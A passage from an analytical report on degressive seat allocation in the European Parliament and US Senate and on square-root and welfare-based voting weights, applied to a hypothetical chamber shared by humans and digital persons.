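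These reversals are small, between 0.3% and 3.3% (own arithmetic). Because the seats were negotiated rather than calculated from a formula, there are no unrounded values to show whether rounding caused the reversals. Pukelsheim and Grimmett point out that the European Council's decisions omit population figures, so nobody can verify from the text that an allocation obeys the rule.

### Two formulas

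In January 2011 the Parliament's constitutional affairs committee convened a meeting in Cambridge to find a formula that could replace the bargaining. The participants unanimously recommended what became known as the Cambridge Compromise. Every state gets five base seats, plus its population divided by a fixed number, the divisor. The result is rounded up to a whole number, with a maximum of 96. On the 2023 figures, a divisor of 754,000 produces a chamber of 720:

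seats = 5 + population/754,000, rounded up, but never more than 96

Malta gets 5 + 0.7, which rounds up to six seats. Germany would get 5 + 110.3, which rounds up to 116, but the ceiling reduces its allocation by 20 seats. Because of the rounding, any state with five base seats and at least one inhabitant reaches the treaty's minimum of six.

The base seats make the formula degressive. Dividing a state's unrounded seats by its population p gives 5/p + 1/754,000 seats per person. The first term shrinks as population grows, while the second is the same for everyone. Base seats make up 88% of Malta's unrounded total and 4% of Germany's (own arithmetic). Rounding up reinforces the effect because a fraction of a seat is a larger share of a small delegation. The *Report on Constituency Delineation and Seat Allocation* praises this two-stage method for achieving degressive proportionality while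 distorting the meaning of "citizens" as little as possible. Each person counts equally except for the effects of the base seats, the ceiling and the rounding.

The formula's weakness is its ceiling, which would leave France with 95 seats to Germany's 96, although Germany has over 15 million more people. The formula would also move 33 seats compared with the current allocation. France would gain fourteen, Italy nine and Spain seven, while Germany would gain none and most of the middle-sized states would lose two or three each. Those middle-sized states seem to have little reason to agree, and each could veto the change because it requires unanimity.

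Pukelsheim and Grimmett's Power Compromise avoids most of this upheaval by reducing the populations before dividing them. It raises each state's population to a power below one, which shrinks large numbers more than small ones. In its 2024 form the rule is:

seats = 4 + population^0.8095/28,321, rounded up

Germany's 83,203,320 people become 2,578,421 adjusted units. Dividing by 28,321 gives 91.04, and adding the four base seats gives 95.04, which rounds up to 96. Malta's 520,971 people become 42,439 units, or 1.5 seats, which the base seats raise to 5.5 and rounding raises to six. Germany's adjusted figure is 3% of its population, compared with 8% for Malta. A state with twice another's population has only about 1.75 times as many units (own arithmetic). The formula would move only seven seats.

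The exponent controls how much population matters. With an exponent of one, the rule becomes the Cambridge Compromise without its ceiling, and with an exponent of zero, every state would have equal seats, as in the Senate. An exponent of one half gives the square root, which has a separate justification, discussed in a later section. Pukelsheim and Grimmett choose the three numbers in the formula to meet seat targets, and no theory of fair representation produces their exponent of 0.8095. The largest state must get 96 seats, the smallest six, and the total must be 720. Any exponent from 0.8095 to 0.81746 would meet those targets, and they take the lowest because it is the most degressive.

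They admit that the adjusted units have no sensible interpretation. Turning 520,971 Maltese people into 42,439 units cannot mean that only 8% of them count, or 8% of each person. They also see a tension between the Union's commitment to equality among its citizens and the extra weight it gives small states. The Power Compromise usefully makes an existing bargain consistent and predictable, but it gives Germans no new reason to accept that bargain. A constitution for humans and digital persons could easily borrow the formula, but it would still have to choose its own floor and ceiling, which the formula does not determine.

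### Müller's transnational lists

Giving small states more seats per person can change which party wins. A party whose voters live mainly in small states will win more seats than an equally popular party whose voters live mainly in large ones. Müller, a political scientist, argued after the 2014 election that the Social Democrats had won the most votes across the Union without becoming the largest group in the Parliament. Differences in turnout also contribute to such mismatches, because a state has the same number of seats however many of its citizens vote.

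Müller nonetheless defends extra seats for small states. Most Europeans follow politics through their own country's media and parties, and members of the Parliament connect that debate with the European one. They can do this well only if each state sends members from its main parties, which a very small state could not do with one or two seats. A 2007 resolution of the Parliament similarly said that the majority and the opposition in each state should both have a voice. This is a good argument for a minimum delegation, but a weaker one for extra seats once a group has enough members to represent its internal disagreements. If humans were a tenth of the voters, a proportional chamber of 720 would already give them 72 seats, so they would need another reason to ask for more.

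He proposes adding seats, filled from Union-wide party lists, to correct the imbalance between parties. Elections within each state would work as they do now. The Union would then calculate how many seats each European party deserved based on its total vote, subtract the seats it had already won in the states, and give it the remaining seats from its Union-wide list.

One of Müller's examples has 180 national seats and 20 Union-wide seats. Party A wins 35% of the vote but only 56 national seats, while Party B wins 33% and 60 national seats. National parties outside any European party hold 15 seats, which leaves 185 of the 200 seats to divide by vote share. Party A is entitled to 65 of them and Party B to 61, so A gets nine Union-wide seats and B gets one. If only the 20 Union-wide seats were divided by vote share, as the Parliament proposed in 2022 for a list of 28, each party would get seven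 and B would still have more seats in total, 67 to 63.

The correction fails if there are too few Union-wide seats. With only seven in the example, Party B's 60 national seats already exceed its entitlement of 57, so it keeps them all and finishes one seat ahead of A. Müller calculates from the 2014 and 2019 results that a chamber of 751 would need 75 to 100 Union-wide seats. He hopes that large states would then accept fewer national seats, because their citizens' votes would count equally in dividing seats between parties. Under his preferred square-root allocation, with a minimum of six seats per state, Germany would fall from 96 national seats to 68. Political agreement looks difficult, since the European Council dropped even the 28 Union-wide seats proposed by the Parliament from its 2023 decision.

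Müller's plan separates a community's presence in the chamber from its power to decide which party leads. Small states can accept this because their citizens spread their votes across the same party families as everyone else, but a threatened minority might not accept it. If humans backed a human party and digital persons backed others, the Union-wide seats would push the human party back towards its share of the vote. Humans would keep their extra voices inside the other parties but lose most of the extra voting strength the guarantee was meant to provide.

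### The method due in 2026 and the effect of enlargement

The European Council has asked the Parliament to propose an objective and lasting method by the end of 2026, and then an updated allocation, if possible by the end of 2027. The Parliament has often said that it wants a mathematical formula, but in its 2023 resolution it said that proposing one was "not politically viable at this stage".

A committee draft followed in January 2024, but Agence Europe reported that its two rapporteurs were not suggesting a concrete formula and wanted to agree on criteria first. The amendments that the European Parliament (2024) published the next month show wide disagreement among members. Antonio Maria Rinaldi of Italy rejected any permanent calculation and wanted to consider states' contributions to the Union's budget. Paulo Rangel of Portugal argued that the seats had to be considered together with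 the Council's voting system, which already takes account of population. After the June 2024 election, the committee's new chair, Sven Simon, told EUobserver that there was still no clear mathematical formula.

The committee's roll-call results on the European Parliament's *Votes* page, which run to 18 March 2026, include no vote on a method. No proposal appears to have emerged since, and the deadline is now less than three months away. The delay is understandable because the reserve has so far let the European Council give some states more seats without taking any away, whereas under a formula some states would immediately lose seats. Parliament is now only 31 seats below the treaty's limit of 751.

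New member states would quickly use up the remaining seats. Müller sees three ways to make room, which are to enlarge the Parliament, lower the six-seat minimum, or give the larger states fewer seats. He rejects a larger chamber as unwieldy and a lower minimum as unfair to the party systems of small states, so he expects inequality to grow. Under the Cambridge Compromise, admitting the current candidates apart from Türkiye would raise the share of seats out of proportion to population from 10.8% to 16.9%. The ratio of seats per inhabitant between the smallest and largest states would rise only from 9.7 to 10. In a Union of 40 that also included Türkiye and Iceland, it would reach 18, because Iceland has fewer people than Malta and would still get six seats.

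Subotić and Dimitrov simulate a smaller enlargement, to the six countries of the Western Balkans. If these countries received seats at the rate of existing states of similar size, they would have 62, and the Parliament would exceed its limit of 751 by 31. To stay within the limit, Subotić and Dimitrov take two seats from Germany and three each from France, Italy, Spain and Poland, with smaller cuts elsewhere. The ratio of Germany's population per seat to Malta's would rise only slightly, to 10.2 (own arithmetic).

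The six newcomers would have 59 seats for about 16.7 million people, while the Netherlands, with slightly more people, would have 29 (own arithmetic). The difference comes from the borders, because six small units get far more seats than one large unit with a similar population. This does limited damage in Europe, where countries rarely divide and every new member needs the consent of the existing ones. A chamber for humans and digital persons would need an equally firm rule about what counts as a unit, or either side could gain seats by splitting into more units.

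### The Lisbon judgment and the replies to it

In June 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Germany could ratify the Treaty of Lisbon, which introduced the present Article 14(2), once it had given its own parliament a stronger role in European decisions. The challengers had argued, among other things, that the treaty moved too much power to institutions without enough democratic legitimacy.

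The Court accepted the unequal seats because it saw the Union as an association of sovereign states rather than a state. In its view, the parliament of a democratic state must be elected by equal votes. The Union's Parliament can depart from equality to keep small peoples represented, because the Union's peoples still govern themselves through their national parliaments. The Court observed that federal states usually tolerate imbalances this large only in a second chamber, such as the American Senate, and not in the chamber that represents the whole people.

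The Court accepted unequal votes in the Parliament, but with conditions. In a passage that Müller quotes, it said that the Union had no decision-making body able "to uniformly represent the will of the people". When the Parliament divides narrowly between political camps, the winning side may not represent most of the citizens who voted. Müller reads the Court as concluding that the Union could not become a full parliamentary democracy and that Germany must always keep a veto over key policies. By this reasoning, a chamber may have unequal votes if other bodies, elected on equal terms, keep the most important powers.

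Jürgen Habermas defends the extra seats for smaller states as a compromise between the equality of citizens and the equality of states. The legal scholar Jelena von Achenbach replied, as Müller recounts, that this misdescribes the Parliament, because members organise themselves in transnational party groups and national interests play little part in their debates. She justifies the extra seats by the need to link national and European debate, an argument Müller adopts. Her reply avoids treating members as delegates of their states, but it does not answer the Court's point that a narrow majority of members can represent a minority of voters.

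Müller's lists would largely remove that problem, since each European party's seats would match its votes. Supporters of the present system can also point to the Council, which usually needs the votes of 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the Union's people, to approve a law. So a majority in the Parliament that represented a minority of citizens could not pass a law on its own. This seems a strong answer to the fear of minority rule, but supporters who rely on it partly concede the Court's point, because the Parliament's decisions then depend on the Council for some of their legitimacy.

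Britain's general election of 1951 differs from the European case, though it might also be used to argue that the Court asks too much. Labour won more votes than the Conservatives but fewer seats, yet few people would deny that the House of Commons is a proper parliament. That result came from the way voters happened to be spread across districts, and no law gave Conservative voters greater weight. The European rule fixes in advance that Germans' votes will count for less than those of the Maltese.

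The judgment gives limited support to extra seats for humans. The Court tolerates unequal votes because Germans and Maltese each have their own state, which keeps the power to govern them on most matters. The same reasoning might apply to a joint chamber with unequal seats if humans and digital persons had separate governments and shared only some decisions. Under a single government, the Court's standard of equal votes would apply to the chamber that represented them all.

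## How large a share each rule would give humans

The table shows the percentage of seats humans would hold under six rules if they shared a government with digital persons and its constitution treated each group as one unit. It covers cases where humans make up 10%, 1% or 0.1% of all voters. The percentages are this report's own calculations, before rounding to whole seats.

| Rule | h = 10% | h = 1% | h = 0.1% |
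|---|---|---|---|
| Equal seats for each unit | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Five base seats each, the rest of 720 by population | 10.6 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Population to the power 0.8095, no base seats | 14.4 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Square root of population | 25 | 9.1 | 3.1 |
| Fixed relative weight of 10 | 52.6 | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Fixed relative weight of 68.5 | 88.4 | 40.9 | 6.4 |

A person in Malta has a relative weight of roughly 10 compared with a person in Germany. The figure of 68.5 is the ratio of California's population to Wyoming's in the U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Apportionment Results Delivered to the President*.

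Three of the rows come from one formula, in which each unit's seats are proportional to its population raised to a power a:

s = h^a / (h^a + (1 − h)^a)

Here a is 0 for equal units, 0.5 for the square root and 0.8095 for the rule based on Pukelsheim and Grimmett's exponent. The two rows with a fixed relative weight k come from a different formula:

s = kh / (kh + 1 − h)

If humans are 1% of voters, there are 99 digital persons for each human. The square-root rule gives digital persons √99, or about 9.95, seats for every human seat. Humans therefore hold one seat in 10.95, or 9.1%.

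The European formulas would do little for a small human minority. Five base seats make up most of Malta's delegation but only 0.7% of a chamber of 720, and humans would have hardly more than that once they were very few. Restoring the four base seats in Pukelsheim and Grimmett's own formula would give humans 14.8%, 2.9% or 0.9% of the seats. The treaty's limits, a minimum of six seats and a maximum of 96, would protect humans better than either formula. Humans would keep at least 5.9% of the seats however numerous digital persons became, though a chamber of two units could have no more than 192 members. The definition of degressive proportionality alone would allow humans at 1% of voters anything from just over 1% of the seats to half of them.

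### Two readings of the Senate

The Senate appears in the table twice, once as equal seats for each unit and once as a weight of 68.5 per person. Both describe the same chamber for today's fifty states, but they give different shares when there are only two units and one keeps growing.

If the precedent is equal seats per unit, humans keep half the chamber as long as any humans exist. If it is the inequality between persons that Americans have tolerated, humans can claim half the seats only while h is at least 1/(1 + k). This threshold is about 1.4% with the Senate's ratio and 9% with Europe's. Starting from equal numbers, a digital population that doubled every month would pass the European threshold in a little over three months and the American one in about six (own arithmetic). Above the threshold, the ratio gives humans more than half the seats. At h = 10%, the Senate's ratio would give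 them 88.4%. The ratio makes more sense as a limit on what the precedent could excuse than as a rule anyone would adopt.

The text of Article V supports the reading by unit, because it protects each state's equal suffrage and mentions no ratio. Nobody chose the figure of 68.5. *Congress and the Territorial Expansion of the United States* (McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal, 1999) points out that a state keeps its two seats no matter how few people live there.

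But people who accept equal representation for states of ordinary size may object when a unit has almost no residents. *Written testimony of Professor Richard Primus* (2021) discusses such a case. The Twenty-Third Amendment gives the district that contains the seat of government at least three presidential electors. If Congress made most of Washington, D.C., a state, the district would shrink to a few federal buildings and probably fewer than a hundred residents, who would still choose three electors. Primus, a law professor, supports statehood but says it makes little sense to give so few people that power. He suggests ways for Congress to neutralise it, such as a law directing the three electors to vote for George Washington.

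Nevada is a less extreme example. *Stacking the Senate, Changing the Nation* (Stewart and Weingast, 1992) gives two estimates of its population when Congress admitted it in 1864, about 21,000 and 26,000. New York had about 3.9 million people in 1860, so the ratio between the two states was between about 150 and 185 to one, far above today's maximum (own arithmetic). The British writer James Bryce called Nevada a "rotten borough", a term for a constituency so small that a patron could control it, but Nevada kept its seats and the Senate kept working. If the precedent is the largest ratio that Americans have tolerated, that ratio depends on whether Nevada counts.

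Another problem with using either state as a model is that humans, in a chamber of two units, would hold all their extra weight as a single group. Wyoming has 68 times California's weight per person but only 2% of the seats, so its advantage has very little effect on its own. A fairer comparison is between the 26 smallest states, which had 17.6% of the people in 2017 and elect 52 senators, and the other 24. A person in the smaller states has about five times the weight of a person in the larger ones. The same calculation for the European Parliament's 22 smaller member states and its five largest gives a ratio of about 1.9.

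With a weight of five, humans would hold 36% of the seats at h = 10%, 4.8% at 1% and 0.5% at 0.1%. They would hold less than half the seats once they fell below about a sixth of the voters (own arithmetic for all figures). This comparison seems the best guide to how much over-representation large groups of citizens have tolerated from one another, and it supports a much smaller weight for humans than the ratio between Wyoming and California does.

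### What a share of the seats is worth

Under simple majority rule, humans with 25% or even 49% of the seats would lose every vote against a digital bloc that always votes together. Human members could still speak, ask questions and sit on committees.

If digital members disagree among themselves, a much smaller share can be valuable. A human bloc that holds a share s of the seats and votes together needs just over (½ − s)/(1 − s) of the other members to win. With 25% of the seats it needs a third of them, with 9.1% it needs 45%, and with 2.4% it needs nearly 49%.

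In a chamber of 100 where nine human members vote together and each of the other 91 tosses a coin, the humans would get their way about 80% of the time. With 25 members they would succeed more than 99% of the time, and with three, 58% (own arithmetic). Parties coordinate how real legislators vote, so the humans' actual success rate would lie somewhere between these figures and zero. How often digital persons vote together could therefore matter more than the choice between, for example, the square root and the European exponent.

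Human members would also have to vote together. If they divided along the same party lines as everyone else, extra seats would bring them few victories as a group. That might be the better outcome, since most questions would then not set humans against the other members.

The voting threshold also matters, because where a decision needs two thirds of the members, any bloc with more than a third of the seats can stop it. Humans would have a third of the seats if they were 20% of voters under the square-root rule, 4.8% with a relative weight of 10, or 0.7% with a relative weight of 68.5 (own arithmetic). A constitution could therefore give humans a veto over a few listed subjects, such as changes to their property rights or their right to vote, without giving them half the seats.

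With exactly half the seats, humans could block any measure if tied votes fail, but they could not pass one alone. In the American Senate, the vice president breaks ties. If a chamber had a similar tie-breaker, elected by all voters together, a digital majority would choose that person, and humans could no longer be sure of blocking a measure when the chamber split evenly between the two groups.

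### Why units would split

So far, all digital persons have belonged to one unit. They would have a strong reason to split it, because every degressive rule gives smaller units more seats per person. Suppose a unit of p + q people has S seats and divides into units of p and q people. The first gets more than pS/(p + q) seats and the second more than qS/(p + q). Those two amounts add up to S, so the new units together have more seats than the old one had, apart from rounding and any scaling needed to keep the chamber the same size.

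Under Pukelsheim and Grimmett's formula, for example, two Germanies of 41.6 million people would get 56 seats each, or 112 in total, compared with 96 for one Germany (own arithmetic, with the divisor unchanged). Nobody expects Germans to split their country for 16 more seats, because they would lose a shared territory, army and history. A digital population might have none of these to lose, and could split with little more than a change in a register.

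Dividing digital persons into more units could greatly reduce the human share. If humans are 1% of voters, the square-root rule gives them 9.1% of the seats against a single digital unit, but only 1.0% if digital persons form 100 equal units. Every rule in the table that depends on units then gives humans about the same share, because there are 101 units of almost equal size and each gets about a 101st of the seats. The equal-units rule guarantees humans half the chamber only while there are two units. With 1,000 digital units, the square-root rule, though meant to protect humans, would give them 0.3% of the seats, less than a third of what they would get under equal votes (own arithmetic).

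Humans could respond by splitting too, claiming a unit for each of the nearly two hundred countries they already live in. If every unit had the same number of seats, the side that could create units faster, or persuade the rest of the chamber to recognise them, would win more seats.

A fixed relative weight avoids this problem because it attaches to persons, however the units are drawn. A weight of 68.5 would still give humans 40.9% of the seats in this example, but that share would shrink as the digital population grew. If a constitution instead reserved a fixed share of seats for humans as a named group, neither splitting units nor digital population growth would reduce that share. This rule would also put no limit on how many times a human's vote could outweigh a digital person's, so it needs the strongest justification.

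### How Congress admitted small states

In the United States, the legislature can create new units. As Primus explains, Congress admits states by ordinary legislation, and it has done so 37 times. Congress needs a state's consent to divide that state, but it may arrange other territory as it likes. As a matter of legal authority alone, he says, it could admit ten neighbourhoods of Washington, D.C., as ten states.

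Before the Civil War, politicians used this power to keep slave states and free states equal in the Senate. The free states had more people and more seats in the House, so the Senate was the South's best hope of protecting slavery. At the end of 1819 there were eleven states of each kind. Admitting Missouri alone would have given the slave states a majority, so Congress paired it with Maine, which had been part of Massachusetts. Arkansas and Michigan entered as another pair in 1836 and 1837. Texas joined in 1845 on terms that allowed it to be divided into as many as five states, but a later plan to divide it failed, partly because Texans did not want to split up.

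This balance is probably the closest American parallel to guaranteeing an outnumbered group half the seats, and that group used it to keep other people enslaved. McCarty and colleagues argue that the balance was never a firm commitment, because settlers kept moving into northern territories and then asking for statehood. In 1850 California entered as a free state with no slave state to match it.

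During the Civil War, with the southern states absent, Republicans admitted new states to strengthen their hold on Congress. A territory had usually needed enough people for one House seat to become a state, which after the 1860 census meant about 127,000. Nevada had perhaps a sixth of that. Senator Benjamin Wade assured his colleagues that it had at least 45,000 people and would have 150,000 within a year, but Stewart and Weingast note that it didn't reach 150,000 until 1950.

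The Dakotas are the best-known disputed case. In 1889 Congress admitted Dakota Territory as two states, with four senators instead of two. North Dakota Studies' *Early Settlement of North Dakota* says the Republican Party pressed for the division because it wanted more power in the Senate. Snopes' *Was Dakota Territory Split Into 2 States To Get More Republican Senators?* also finds that motive, but quotes the historian Elwyn Robinson as writing that local leaders had planned a division from the beginning. The railways ran east and west, so the northern and southern halves had little contact. Democrats also voted for the bill, which admitted Montana too, a state they expected to win. Such mixed motives make it hard to write a rule against splitting for advantage, because people who want a new unit can usually give a respectable reason for it.

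The party that created the new seats did not always benefit from them. Republican senators from the new western states were more moderate than those from elsewhere, and they often opposed the party on currency. Nevada itself regularly deserted the Republicans later in the century. McCarty and colleagues conclude that lasting dominance through expansion "proved elusive". Splitting would be safer for someone who could choose the minds in a new unit and be fairly sure how they would vote.

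Washingtonian's *Harvard Law Review Article Advocates Turning DC's Neighborhoods Into 127 States* (2020) describes an anonymous note that proposed shrinking the District of Columbia to a few federal buildings and admitting its 127 neighbourhoods as states. The new states would elect 254 of 354 senators, or 72%, and Wyoming's share of the chamber would drop from 2% to less than 0.6% (own arithmetic). Wyoming would keep its equal suffrage under Article V, because it would still have as many senators as every other state. Article V does not protect a state's share of the chamber.

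Humans with a similar guarantee would also need a say over the creation of new units. Each member of the European Union has such a say, because it can veto the accession of a new member. In the United States, a majority in each chamber of Congress and the president's signature are enough to admit a new state.

### Where digital voters would live

Digital persons might not need units of their own. If they voted as residents of existing states, they could live in small states and benefit from the Senate's small-state advantage.

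The 26 smallest states' 17.6% share of the population is about 58 million people, based on the total of 331.1 million in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Apportionment Population and Number of Representatives by State*. Slightly more than 58 million digital persons could elect 52 senators if they were spread so that they outnumbered the humans in each of those states. Humans would still be 85% of the country's population (own arithmetic).

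Fewer might be enough, because human children cannot vote and digital persons could start as adults. If some humans in those states voted with them, they would need even fewer. On Orts's figures, states with less than 8% of the people elect enough senators to block a constitutional amendment, so about 26 million digital residents in those states could prevent humans from changing the rule afterwards. A digital population that started with one mind and doubled every month would pass 58 million in its 26th month, seven months before it outnumbered all the humans on Earth (own arithmetic). Digital persons could therefore win control of the chamber, which people cite as a precedent for protecting humans, well before equal votes would have given them a majority.

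Humans could do the same thing in principle. Fewer than 600,000 Californians could take over Wyoming's elections by moving there, but they would have to leave their homes and jobs, and no such migration has happened so far. A digital person might be able to move just by having her software run in a different data centre.

Whether that counted as moving would depend on how the law defined her residence. If digital persons legally lived where their hardware was, the owners of data centres would decide where they voted, and cheap land and electricity might lead those owners to build in thinly populated states anyway. If digital persons could choose where to register, a party could organise them to fill the small states one by one. A legislature might instead put all of them in a single new state with no territory, which would give them two senators out of 102 even if there were billions of them.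 So the rule of two senators per state could leave humans with 98% of the Senate or with less than half of it, depending on where the law said digital persons lived.

The European Parliament would be harder to capture in this way. Each member state fills its seats by proportional representation, so a group that just outnumbers everyone else wins about half of them instead of all. Half a million digital persons in Malta would win about three seats, but in Germany they would have only enough votes for a little over half a seat (own arithmetic). The Union also reviews the allocation as populations change. A small state that filled up with digital persons would gain seats at the next review but lose much of its advantage per head, whereas Wyoming would have two senators whatever its population.

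## Equal influence, stakes and the square-root rule

Most defenders of the Senate and the European Parliament admit that people in large units get less than an equal vote, but give a reason for it. Others try to derive unequal seats from equality itself. The best known of these arguments leads to the square-root rule, which would give humans 9.1% of the seats if they were 1% of voters. If such an argument worked, digital persons would have little to complain about, because equal treatment would require giving them fewer seats per head.

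### How Penrose derived the rule

In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose asked how many votes nations of different sizes should have in an international assembly. *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) reports that he defined voting power as the probability that one person's vote changes the result when everyone else votes at random. Suppose each nation decides a yes-or-no question by majority, and its delegate then votes that way in the assembly. A citizen changes the assembly's result only if her vote decides how her delegate votes and her delegate's vote decides the result.

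In a unit of three voters, one voter decides the result when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. In a unit of five, the other four must split two against two. Six of the sixteen equally likely combinations do this, so the probability is 37.5%. For a large number of voters n, the probability is approximately

√(2/(πn))

If everyone votes at random, the chance that one voter decides the result is about 8% in a unit of 100 voters and 0.8% in a unit of 10,000. A voter in the larger unit therefore has a tenth of the influence over her delegate, although her unit has a hundred times as many voters. Random votes tend to cancel out, so larger electorates produce closer results in percentage terms. The standard deviation of the vote share is 5 percentage points with 100 voters and half a point with 10,000.

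For every citizen to have the same influence over the final outcome, a delegate's power must grow with √n to offset the citizen's smaller influence inside a larger unit. Penrose concluded that a nation of 400 million people should have ten times as many votes as a nation of 4 million. If votes were proportional to population, each citizen of the larger nation would have ten times the influence of a citizen of the smaller one.

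The same assumption also supports the rule through the expected gap between the winning and losing sides, which is about 8 people in a unit of 100 and about 80 in a unit of 10,000 (own arithmetic). When a delegate follows her unit's majority, the minority offsets an equal number of people in the majority, so the net support behind her vote also grows only with the square root of the population.

### Why power differs from weight

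A delegate's weight is the number of votes she casts, while her power is the probability that those votes decide the result. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) gives the example of four delegates with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. Any two of the first three can outvote the other two delegates, so those three have equal power and the delegate with two votes has none.

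In a large chamber where no unit dominates, power is usually close to proportional to weight. Gelman and his co-authors found that, if votes are random, assuming proportionality misstates every state's power in the American Electoral College by less than 10%. Power also depends on the threshold for a decision. *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* (2018) describes the Jagiellonian Compromise, a proposal for the Council of the European Union that combines square-root weights with a formula for the threshold. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) explains that with the right threshold, power as well as weight follows the square root of population. According to *From a toy model to the double square root voting system*, experts have usually proposed thresholds between 60% and 74%.

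No such adjustment would work in a chamber with one human delegate and one digital delegate, because either one delegate wins every vote or each can block the other. With 99 digital persons for every human, Penrose's rule requires the digital delegate to have about ten times the human delegate's power, and no distribution of votes produces that ratio. The rule can help humans only in a chamber that has more units or whose members do not vote as two blocs.

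### What election results show

If people voted independently at random, the average percentage margin in an election would be proportional to n^−0.5, where n is the number of voters, so elections would be much closer in large places than in small ones. Gelman and colleagues tested this on state results in presidential elections from 1960 to 2000 and found that the margin was roughly proportional to n^−0.16. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000. Under random voting, its typical margin would be 16% of Vermont's, while the fitted curve predicts 56% (own arithmetic).

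Gelman and his co-authors found much the same in elections to both chambers of American state legislatures, to the House of Representatives between 1896 and 1992, and to the Senate, as well as in European national elections between 1950 and 1998. Across all these elections, margins shrank roughly in proportion to n^−0.1, where n is the number of voters, so the probability of casting a decisive vote fell at about n^−0.9. Equal influence would then require weights that grow with n^0.9, which is close to ordinary proportionality. Humans at 1% of voters would get 1.6% of the seats, instead of 9.1% under the square-root rule (own arithmetic). They hesitate to recommend the 0.9 power, since proportional weights are nearly the same and easier to explain.

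They think the coin-flip model fails because a recession or a scandal moves many voters in the same direction. To check this, they took presidential votes from the 435 congressional districts, removed the national swing, and shuffled the districts at random among the states to break up any regional pattern. Margins in these imaginary states shrank in proportion to n^−0.494, close to the n^−0.5 that Penrose's rule assumes. So the method can detect the square-root pattern, which real elections lack.

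Defenders of the rule reply that a constitution should ignore how people happen to vote. The economist Dennis Leech, whom Gelman and his co-authors quote, argues that every combination of votes should count equally because every voter has the right to choose. Gelman and his co-authors agree that nobody should adjust weights to suit passing political patterns. But they argue that treating voters equally does not require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely, because a model can treat all voters alike and still allow for neighbours influencing one another. This seems right, and it matters for future digital voters, because having no data on how they would vote does not justify assuming that they would vote independently.

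Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, model a choice among a range of policies instead of a yes-or-no vote. They find that the square-root rule is fair when citizens' preferences are independent and follow the same distribution everywhere, but that even modest polarisation between units soon makes plain proportionality the fair rule. *The Mean Voter, the Median Voter, and Welfare-Maximizing Voting Weights* adds that if preferences really were distributed this way, nobody should much mind redrawing the boundaries to make the units equal in size.

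The square-root rule assumes that people's opinions are independent, which is awkward for anyone who wants to use it to protect humans. If humans and digital persons had the same spread of independent opinions, a legislature could mix them in equal districts. The reason to keep them in separate units is that they may disagree as groups, and if they do, the assumption is false.

### Expected majorities and identical copies

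In *On the Weights of Nations*, Barberà and Jackson (2006) ask which voting weights would maximise citizens' total welfare, whether or not citizens have equal influence. They conclude that a delegate's vote should count in proportion to the average net support behind it over many decisions, as long as opinions in different countries are independent. If 62% of a country favours a measure and 38% opposes it, the net support is 24% of the population.

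One of their examples has two countries of one person each and a third country of three people, all with independent opinions. Each person gains 1 if she gets her way and loses 1 if she does not. The third country splits 3–0 a quarter of the time and 2–1 the rest of the time, so its expected surplus of majority over minority is 1.5. Weights of 1, 1 and 1.5 have the same effect as one vote per country, since any two countries can outvote the third, and the expected total gain is 1.75. Proportional weights of 1, 1 and 3 would let the third country decide everything, and the expected total gain would fall to 1.5.

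To apply this to large countries, Barberà and Jackson divide each population into blocks, such as farmers or union members. People in a block always agree, and different blocks are independent. If blocks are the same size everywhere, larger countries have more of them, and the ideal weight grows roughly with the square root of population. With blocks of a million people, Germany's weight would be 7.3 and France's 6.2. If every country instead has the same number of blocks, the weight is proportional to population. The Treaty of Nice gave countries Council votes that fit the equal-sized version well, but Barberà and Jackson suspect that reality lies between the two versions.

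A copy-family whose members always vote alike would be a perfect block. Suppose the three people in the third country are copies of one mind. Their surplus is always 3, so the ideal weights become 1, 1 and 3, and the copies decide every question. The expected total gain is 3, compared with 2.5 under one vote per country (own arithmetic). But under Penrose's measure, each copy would have no influence, no matter how much weight her delegate had, because the other copies would vote together whatever she did and she could never change her country's decision.

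The table applies the surplus rule to 10,000 humans and 990,000 digital persons in two units (own arithmetic).

| How people vote | Expected human surplus | Expected digital surplus | Human share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone independently | 80 | 794 | 9.1% |
| Humans independently, digital persons in 99 copy-families of 10,000 | 80 | about 80,000 | 0.1% |
| All humans alike, all digital persons alike | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1.0% |
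| All humans alike, digital persons independently | 10,000 | 794 | 93% |

If each copy counts as a separate person, a copy-family gets weight in proportion to its numbers, and the square-root rule no longer justifies over-representing humans. Humans who disagreed among themselves would get even less than proportional weight, because their votes would largely cancel out while each family's votes added up. Counting a whole family as one voter would change these results, but that needs a separate argument.

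Humans would not need extra seats if digital persons were divided almost evenly on every question, even though the last row seems to make a good case for giving them some. In a single electorate with equal votes, 10,000 united humans would then win nearly every vote. Barberà and Jackson point out that a direct vote of all citizens is the most efficient arrangement in their model. Unequal weights only make up for information lost when a delegate reports her unit's majority but not its size, and a chamber whose members reflected the opinions on both sides would lose much less of that information.

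In the model, the voting threshold is a separate question. If people lose twice as much from an unwanted change as they gain from a wanted one, the ideal threshold is two thirds of the total weight. With weights of 1, 1 and 3, the largest country then needs at least one ally. This reasoning could justify some protection for minorities without giving anyone extra votes, but not much for a very small minority. Humans with 1% of the weight could block a united digital majority only if people lost at least 99 times as much from an unwanted change as they gained from a wanted one (own arithmetic).

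### The diminishing value of winning

*Optimal Apportionment* (Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues, 2013) argues for degressive seats without assuming that people in the same unit vote independently. In its model, each person cares about how often collective decisions go her way, but each further increase is worth less to her than the one before, so rising from 50% to 60% matters more than rising from 90% to 100%. The paper compares each win to a dollar, which means less to someone who has already collected many.

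Suppose one unit has five people and four other units have one person each. People in the same unit agree, the units' opinions are independent, and winning a fraction p of decisions is worth √p to each person. There are three obvious ways to distribute the votes (own arithmetic):

- Proportional votes let the large unit decide everything. Its members always win and the others win half the time, so the total value is 5 × 1 + 4 × 0.707 = 7.83.
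- With three votes instead of five, the large unit loses when all four small ones oppose it, which happens one time in sixteen. Its members win 93.75% of the time and the others 56.25%, for a total of 5 × 0.968 + 4 × 0.75 = 7.84.
- With one vote per unit, everyone wins 68.75% of the time, and the total falls to 9 × 0.829 = 7.46.

The moderately degressive rule does best by a small margin. If every win were worth the same, the totals would be 7, 6.94 and 6.19, and proportional votes would do best.

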